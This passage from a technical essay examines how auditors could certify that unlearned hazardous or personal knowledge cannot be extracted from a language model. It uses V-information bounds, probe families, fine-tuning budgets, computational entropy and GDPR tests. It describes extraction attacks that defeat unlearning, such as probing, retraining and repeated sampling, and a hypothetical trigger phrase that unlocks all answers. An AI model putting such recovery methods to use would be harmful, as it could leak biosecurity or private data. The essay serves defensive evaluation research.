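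I_V(X→Y) ≤ 2 − (sample loss of f̂) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

For WMDP at 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.13 bits.

The complexity of the family still matters, because a flexible family can reach a low sample loss by fitting noise. As in the earlier case of saturation, an unrestricted linear probe on Zephyr-7B's 4,096 coordinates can usually fit every answer in WMDP. Its sample loss is then close to zero, so the bound is the full 2 bits for any model. With R_N = 5/√N, fitting noise lowers an ignorant model's sample loss by at most 0.24 bits on average. The auditor could then typically certify an upper bound of about 0.37 bits, a third of the bound from the original theorem.

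When there are more questions than coordinates, a common approximation for the effect of fitting noise is the number of free parameters divided by 2N, in nats, where N is the number of questions. A four-option linear probe on Zephyr-7B has about 12,300 free parameters, so the effect at 130,000 questions is about 0.07 bits. The sampling margin adds 0.02 bits. An auditor with that many independent questions might therefore certify that an ignorant model has at most about 0.09 bits of usable information.

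Limiting the size of the weights reduces the need for data. If a linear score has weights of length at most W and activations of length at most A, its Rademacher complexity is at most WA/√N. Xu and colleagues work out one such case, in which a linear function predicts the mean of a bell curve and the norm of the weights is at most 1. (Their final formula contains a 1 where the theorem's 4R_N gives a 4, so the correct margin at 95% confidence is about 25% wider.)

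A limit on the weights also removes predictors from the family, and these may include the ones that can recover the knowledge. A strict norm limit excludes the earlier probe, which used weights 100 times as large to make up for the way RMU shrinks differences between activations. V-information could then be near zero while an extractor who ignores the limit recovers everything. Raising W by a factor of 100 allows the probe again, but it also multiplies the complexity bound by 100, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as many questions.

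Raising the lower limit on probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1 would halve B but have a similar drawback. No predictor could then give any of the four answers more than 70%, so complete knowledge would register as at most 1.49 bits. The auditor can impose the limit by mixing a small constant into every probability, but this makes the training problem non-convex, and the auditor loses the proof that training found the best predictor. Restricting the weights so that no two scores differ by more than about 3.5 also keeps every probability at or above 0.01, and the problem stays convex.

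The auditor could also estimate complexity from the actual questions. *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025) notes that such an estimate is sometimes tighter than a worst-case bound. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes how to compute it by simulating random labels, which takes some computation. For log-linear predictors, about half of the random labels favor lowering the log probability of an answer, which makes the search for the best-matching predictor non-convex. The simulation may miss the best match and understate R_N, which could make the certificate's error bound too small.

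Generating more questions automatically helps less than their number suggests. *RippleBench* (2025) generates 352,961 questions from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP by finding related Wikipedia articles and writing five questions about each. If the questions were independent, the theorem's sampling term would be 0.06 bits. But questions about the same article overlap, and many concern subjects far from the original hazard. The correct answer is also B or C in 82% of the questions, which reduces the entropy of the answer letter to 1.68 bits. An auditor who assumed 2 bits would therefore overestimate every model's usable information by 0.32 bits. Shuffling the options would fix this imbalance but not the overlap between questions.

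### What an average hides

Even an average of 0.01 bits per question could mean that the answers to 0.5% of four-option questions are fully recoverable and nothing is recoverable about the rest. In a set the size of WMDP, that is about 18 questions. The certificate would be true, but it would offer little reassurance if one of the 18 concerned the hardest step in making a pathogen.

The pointwise V-information of Ethayarajh and colleagues can help to find such leaks, because it gives each question its own value:

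PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the best predictor in V without the input and g′ is the best with it. If the four answers are equally likely and g′ gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.9, the value is 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 bits. If g′ gives it 0.1, the value is 2 − 3.32 = −1.32 bits. A negative value means that g′ gave the recorded answer a lower probability than g did, perhaps because that answer is wrong. When the values are averaged, negative ones can partly cancel the positive ones that come from real leaks.

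Pointwise values are least reliable when there is little usable information, which is the case a certificate of absence concerns. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the values that different language models gave to the same examples. The correlations were above 0.80 on a dataset with plenty of usable information, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a harder dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. They would expect a correlation close to zero on a dataset with no usable information. A high value on a single question may therefore be due to chance, especially if the auditor picks the highest of several thousand. Repeating the audit with new probes and rephrased questions would help show whether a high value reflects chance or a leak.

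An auditor might instead average the values over a subject, such as smallpox. This average is not the V-information for smallpox, because g′ is the best predictor for the whole question set. Suppose half of an audit's yes-or-no questions are about virology and half about toxicology. One activation coordinate is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" in virology, with the signs reversed in toxicology. If the activations reveal nothing else about the answers, the best log-linear predictor for the whole set gives this coordinate zero weight, and every pointwise value is zero. An extractor who trains only on virology questions can get the full bit. The auditor therefore has to train a separate probe for each subject that matters, with only that subject's questions as training data.

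### Questions and prompts outside the sample

The theorem assumes that the auditor draws questions independently from the distribution D that the certificate specifies. Li and colleagues had experts write WMDP's questions around the stages of a possible attack, so the questions are not a random sample of hazardous knowledge. There is no list of all the relevant facts to sample from, so D can only be something like "questions that these experts would write under these rules". Even then, the questions may not be independent. If they came in groups of five, with each group testing the same fact, WMDP would have only about 730 independent items, and the margin would grow from 0.13 to 0.30 bits.

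An attacker also chooses what to ask. In the example with an average of 0.01 bits, an attacker who asks only about the 0.5% of facts that leak gets 2 bits from every question. Collecting more questions from D makes the estimate of the average more precise, but no more relevant to this attacker.

Comparing a model's accuracy with a known distribution is easier than certifying a family of predictors, because there is only one predictor to evaluate. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives CWM, a language model for code, a score of 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, with a 95% margin of 2.3 percentage points. That margin applies to the model's own answers to questions like these, not to the accuracy someone could get by probing or retraining it.

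The prompt matters as well as the fact, because a model may store a fact in its weights without computing it in response to a particular question. No probe on the activations from that question can then find the fact. The same prompt can also produce many different answers, since deployed models usually choose their words partly at random. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most tests of unlearning check only the answer produced by always choosing the most likely next word. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that random sampling recovered most or all of the information that the unlearning methods they tested had seemed to remove.

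To put an upper bound on such leaks, Scholten and colleagues sample n answers to a fixed prompt, count how many reveal the secret, and calculate the highest leak rate consistent with that count. This assumes that leaks can be identified without error. If none of 1,000 answers leaks, the chance that the next one does is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For leaks measured on a sliding scale, their more general bound gives 3.9% for the same number of samples. These bounds need no Rademacher term, because the model and the sampling method are fixed in advance.

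A leak rate of 0.3% can still be too high if an attacker can try many times. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak is 17% in 64 attempts and 95% in 1,000. The bound also applies to only one prompt. To cover all 3,668 WMDP questions with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 3.7 million samples. If none of them leaked, the auditor could certify a leak rate of at most 1.1% for each question. Other prompts would remain untested. If the model reveals everything when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and that phrase occurs in one prompt per million, a random sample of 3,668 prompts has a 0.4% chance of including it. The phrase adds at most two millionths of a bit to the average, so a certificate based on that sample could be correct about the average even though anyone who knows the phrase can extract every answer.

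## Choosing the family from the adversary

Certifying that knowledge is absent from a model requires a family of predictors that represents whoever might want the knowledge, but researchers usually pick a family because it is easy to train. A customer who can only send prompts has very different methods available from a laboratory with a copy of the weights, so a family that suits one will give a wrong estimate of what the other can extract.

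### What the family must do

The family must be able to express the base rate. If it can't, V-information depends partly on how badly the family predicts without the activations. In the earlier example of a family that lacked the right constant predictor, V-information was 0.66 bits for a target with only 0.47 bits of entropy. If V includes the base rate, V-information can't exceed the mutual information.

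The family V must also contain the methods that are easiest for the extractor to use. A certificate limits what members of V can extract, so it doesn't protect against methods that are neither in V nor close to a member. Extractors will normally try the easiest methods first, and these are not necessarily the mathematically simplest. Undoing the MiMiC steering method took one extra step because its design was public. Retraining on a few hundred facts recovered much of what linear probes had missed after RMU. A family of elaborate probes that leaves out fine-tuning therefore doesn't represent someone who has the weights.

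Another requirement concerns whatever processing follows the point where the auditor measures. Let t be that processing. V is closed under t if, for every predictor q in V, the predictor that first applies t and then q is also in V. It follows that

H_V(Y|t(X)) = inf over q in V of E[−log₂ q[t(X)](Y)] ≥ inf over r in V of E[−log₂ r[X](Y)] = H_V(Y|X)

because the second infimum covers all the combined predictors and possibly others. Subtracting both sides from H_V(Y) gives I_V(t(X)→Y) ≤ I_V(X→Y). Closure therefore restores the data processing inequality for this family and this kind of processing. The guarantee that Ravfogel and colleagues give for two-output classifiers depends on such a closure property. Log-linear predictors are closed under linear maps but not under a classifier that picks one of several labels, which is why the four-quadrant attack succeeds.

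The family also needs a stated budget of compute, data and access, because V-information saturates without limits. Finzi and colleagues criticise V-entropy for limiting how long a predictor takes to run but not how long it takes to find. The best member of V may be a model that only infinite data or infinite compute would produce. In a footnote, they mention the remedy of admitting only the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network, as the fine-tuning family described earlier does.

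Finally, the auditor must be able to optimize over the family well enough to get an upper bound. That is feasible for convex families but generally not for neural networks.

### Where the requirements conflict

None of the four families in the table meets every requirement.

| Family | Extractor it represents | Expresses the base rate? | Closed under later processing? | Budget to state | Upper bound? |
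|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear probes | Someone who reads activations and trains a simple classifier | Yes, with a constant term | Only under linear maps | Layer, weight limit | Yes |
| Kernel or small neural probes | Someone who reads activations and has more skill or computing power | Yes, with a constant term | Not in general | Layer, kernel settings or network size, training | For a fixed kernel with limited weights, but not for neural probes |
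| Generative decoders | Someone who can also run the model again on its own output | Only if the auditor adds it | Covers repeated use of the model, but not other steps | Layer, training data, number of attempts | In principle for exact wording, but rarely useful |
| Budgeted fine-tuning | Someone who has the weights | Only if the auditor adds it | No, since further training exceeds the budget | Steps, examples and their source, learning rates | No |

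Closure and optimization conflict most directly. Closing the log-linear family under every classifier with several outputs turns it into a family of neural networks, and the auditor loses the proof that training found the best predictor. The conflict is milder when the auditor knows the processing in advance. A language model's layers are fixed, so a probe on layer 20 is also a predictor on layer 10 that first runs the ten layers in between. (This requires X to include the activations for every token, since later layers combine them.) The auditor can train a log-linear probe on each layer and treat them all as one family. If V combines the families V₁ to V_k, and each can express the base rate, then

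I_V(X→Y) = the largest of I_V₁(X→Y), …, I_V_k(X→Y)

because the best predictor in the combined family is the best predictor in one of its parts. A model with 32 layers then needs 32 convex problems instead of one intractable one, though the larger family has more opportunity to fit noise. An extractor who adds a nonlinear step of their own remains outside it.

An auditor could find the best generative decoder for a layer and use it to set an upper bound on usable information, because the log loss of a written answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and each of these is convex in the decoder's weights. But a decoder has so many more weights than WMDP has questions that the best one would fit almost any set of answers, making the bound too high for any model to pass. The bound would also apply only to the exact wording of the answers, whereas an extractor would accept a paraphrase.

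Fine-tuning takes fewer resources than most methods for someone who has the weights, but it is the family for which an upper bound on usable information is hardest to obtain. An auditor can prove a bound only by assuming an extractor weaker than the real one, and otherwise has to rely on the fact that the attacks tried have failed.

Ignoring the difficulty of training is sometimes harmless. The best log-linear probe is at least as good as any that an extractor could train on limited data, so an upper bound based on the best probe also holds for that extractor. Ignoring the difficulty is a problem for a rich family, because the family includes a predictor that has memorised every answer.

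### All efficient algorithms

Cryptographers aim for security against every efficient algorithm, including ones that nobody has invented, instead of listing the methods an attacker might use. Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, study how much randomness a quantity appears to have to an observer with limited computing power and some related information. Their definitions start from min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the best possible guess is right.

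In the notation of an audit, the answer Y has computational entropy of at least k bits given the activations X if there is a substitute Y′ such that:

- Y′ has min-entropy of at least k bits given X
- no circuit of size s can tell the pair (X, Y) from the pair (X, Y′) with an advantage of more than ε

A circuit here is a fixed computation built from simple logical steps, and its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the real pair and how often it does so for the substitute. This version is called HILL entropy, after the initials of the four researchers who introduced the idea. Suppose the activations contain well-encrypted answers to four-choice questions. X then determines Y, so the ordinary conditional entropy is zero. But if no small circuit can tell the true answers from random letters, the computational entropy is 2 bits.

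Hsiao and colleagues also define unpredictability entropy, which is closer to what a probe measures. Y has k bits of unpredictability entropy given X if no circuit of size s can guess Y from X with probability above 2⁻ᵏ. If the best such circuit guesses correctly 31% of the time, Y has about 1.69 bits.

For a multiple-choice target, computational entropy based on Shannon entropy instead of min-entropy is essentially the conditional V-entropy for the family of all efficient predictors. The conditional V-entropy exceeds the ordinary conditional entropy by the smallest KL divergence between the true answers and the predictions of any member of V, where KL divergence is the extra log loss from using the wrong probabilities. Vadhan and Zheng (2011), in *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions*, prove that if Y has a limited number of possible values, it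 has at least H(Y|X) + δ bits of this computational entropy exactly when no efficient algorithm can produce answers whose KL divergence from the truth is at most δ.

The equivalence fails for long answers. Vadhan and Zheng's example is a one-way function, whose input is hard to find from the output but easy to check. Anyone can therefore tell the true input from a random substitute, so the input has negligible computational entropy even though it is very hard to produce. An auditor testing for a written laboratory protocol faces the same problem, because an extractor may be able to recognise the right protocol without being able to write it.

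Cryptographic guarantees also depend on a security parameter n, such as the length of a key, which a designer can increase for more security. The circuit size s may be any polynomial in n, while ε must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. The proofs usually depend on a hardness assumption. One of Hsiao and colleagues' main results assumes that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo the product of two secret primes without knowing the primes.

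A trained language model has no such parameter to increase, and none of the unlearning methods discussed so far comes with a proof that recovering the knowledge is as hard as a problem of this kind. Facts about the world would be a problem even with such a proof, because a small circuit can contain a table of the answers and still count as efficient. Cryptography avoids this by drawing the secret at random, so that nobody can build it into the circuit beforehand. The birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment were also random, unlike the facts of virology.

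### A limit on running time

Finzi and colleagues classify observers by how long they can compute. They consider every program that can both produce samples and calculate probabilities within T steps on a fixed universal computer. For a target Y and an input X, P* is the program in this set that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(Y|X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The two terms at the minimum have their own names:

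- epiplexity, S_T(Y|X) = |P*|, is the structure that the observer can learn
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(Y|X) = E[−log₂ P*(Y|X)], is what remains unpredictable

In machine learning applications, X and Y stand for a whole dataset instead of a single question and answer.

Adding the program's length to its log loss would help an auditor with saturation. Guessing the answers to 1,000 four-choice questions gives a log loss of 2,000 bits. A lookup table removes that loss but adds about 2,000 bits of program, so the total stays about the same. If the activations contain the answers in a simple form, a 300-bit program might reduce the loss to 200 bits, for a total of 500. The two programs are almost equally good by V-information, but the totals show that only the second gets its answers from the activations.

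A time limit also makes closure easier to handle. Let V_T be the family of all predictors that run within T steps. If processing t takes τ steps, then running t followed by a member of V_T takes about T + τ steps. The combined predictor therefore belongs to the family with that larger limit, and

I_{V_T}(t(X)→Y) ≤ I_{V_{T+τ}}(X→Y)

The auditor doesn't need V_T to be closed. It is enough to certify a budget that leaves time for the processing that follows.

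Finzi and colleagues present T as a single limit on training and running a model, and their estimates count both. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and evaluating it takes 2N more for each test token. But the formal definition selects the best program, however hard it would be to find. Training time counts only because a program that stores the network's weights is long, while a short program has to rebuild them by training the network.

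Epiplexity alone can't show that a named piece of knowledge is absent, because it is low both when a short program can read the answers straight from the activations and when the answers look random and the best program guesses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. An auditor would therefore need the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which plays the role of the conditional V-entropy. In practice, researchers estimate H_T by training neural networks, which tends to overstate unpredictability, as a poorly trained probe does.

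The theory suggests a new way to compare models. The definitions let the observer start with a fixed string, such as a model's weights. An auditor could give one observer the unlearned model and another a reference model, then compare how many bits each needs to describe the correct answers within the same time limit. Finzi and colleagues mention conditioning on a model but don't develop the idea.

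### Means reasonably likely to be used

Data protection law limits the extractor to what people can realistically be expected to do. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) takes its standard for AI models from Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Recital 26 excludes anonymous information from the GDPR's rules.

The EDPB's opinion requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. An auditor would have to put an upper bound on the leakage for each person, and pointwise values are too noisy to do that reliably.

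Under the opinion, regulators should consider extraction through direct access to the model as well as through ordinary queries, including by unintended third parties. They may expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, than for one that only employees can use. They should also consider what additional information an extractor may have. A predictive family can represent this information as an extra input to the predictor, such as the diagnosis in the chest X-ray experiment.

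In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name, and only the Board could link the codes to names. The Court held that the comments remained personal data for the Board but might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in some other way, such as by cross-checking.

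In terms of V-information, the Board's family contains a function that looks up the code, and Deloitte's doesn't. The Court added that data can become personal again if they pass to someone with better means of identification. A certificate for one recipient of a model therefore doesn't cover anyone else that recipient might give the model to.

The legal question also determines whose view matters. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Board's duty to tell people which recipients would get their data depended on the Board's own view when it collected the data, not on what Deloitte could later do with the comments. Likewise, a low V-information value for an outside extractor would not settle all of a developer's obligations.

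A predictive family can express much of this legal test:

- time and computing cost, as limits on training and running
- available technology, as the methods the family includes
- the setting of the release, as access to outputs, activations or weights
- additional information, as extra inputs

V can't express how likely anyone is to try a method, or properly represent a legal prohibition. The Court accepts that a means of identification may not be reasonably likely to be used if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. An auditor could remove a forbidden method from V, but the method would still work for someone willing to break the law. Removing it may be acceptable when the adversary is a company bound by contract, but not when the adversary is a group trying to make a weapon.

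The legal test also covers only personal data. Knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible isn't about an identifiable person, so the GDPR sets no threshold for it. A biosecurity auditor can describe extractors the way the law does but has to choose the acceptable risk on other grounds.

The test may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendments to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council's position would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, the kind of coding used in the Banco Popular case. The Council still had to negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions.

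### Certificates that expire

A certificate reflects the extractors available on the day of the audit, but extractors improve. *Condensed Unpredictability* (2015) notes that computational entropy can fall as one considers more powerful adversaries. The EDPB tells regulators to consider technological developments as well as current technology. To account for this, an auditor could give the certificate an expiry date, or replace its single number with a curve showing how many bits an extractor can obtain at each budget.

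The expiry date is easy to calculate if the only change is that computing gets cheaper. Suppose an audit covers a budget B, extractors can afford b today, and the amount of computing they can afford doubles every d years. The certificate then lasts

d · log₂(B/b) years

With B equal to 100 times b and a doubling time of one year, the certificate lasts about 6.6 years. Better methods are harder to predict. A method that recovers the same knowledge with a tenth of the training would shorten the certificate's life by 3.3 years, and a method outside the family could end it immediately. The auditor should therefore repeat the audit by the calculated date at the latest, since the certificate may not hold until then.

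A curve shows how close the model is to failing. The hypothetical figures below give the bits per four-choice question that fine-tuning recovers from an unlearned model and from a reference model.

| Training budget (operations) | Unlearned model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.70 | 1.65 |

An audit that stopped at 10¹⁵ operations would find only 0.05 bits and look reassuring, although ten times as much training recovers 0.60. At 10¹⁹ the two models are almost equal, because by then both have learned the answers from the training data. The gap between them at 10¹⁶ is the evidence that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge.

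The 6ND formula can put earlier experiments on a similar scale. The largest DETER model needed about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text, and the model with document filtering alone needed about 6 × 10¹⁴. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning run took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The budget must also account for the data, because retraining on examples from the forget set can recover far more than retraining on the same amount of unrelated text. The auditor therefore needs a separate curve for each source of data.

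V-information can't fall as the training budget grows, so an auditor who measures a lower value at a larger budget should keep the higher value from the smaller budget. Time-bounded entropy typically falls as T grows, but this isn't guaranteed. Finzi and colleagues give a counterexample, which is possible because the program with the shortest total length need not be the one that predicts best.

For fine-tuning, every point on the curve is only a lower bound, but publishing the curve with its methods would let other researchers add stronger attacks and raise any points that are too low.

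Expiry dates work best for a model its developer still controls. If a new attack appears, the developer can withdraw the model, restrict access or repeat the unlearning. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so an extractor can keep a copy until better methods arrive. The budget for an open model therefore has to cover extractors for as long as the knowledge is harmful. For a person's medical history that may be a lifetime, and a method for making a pathogen may never become harmless.
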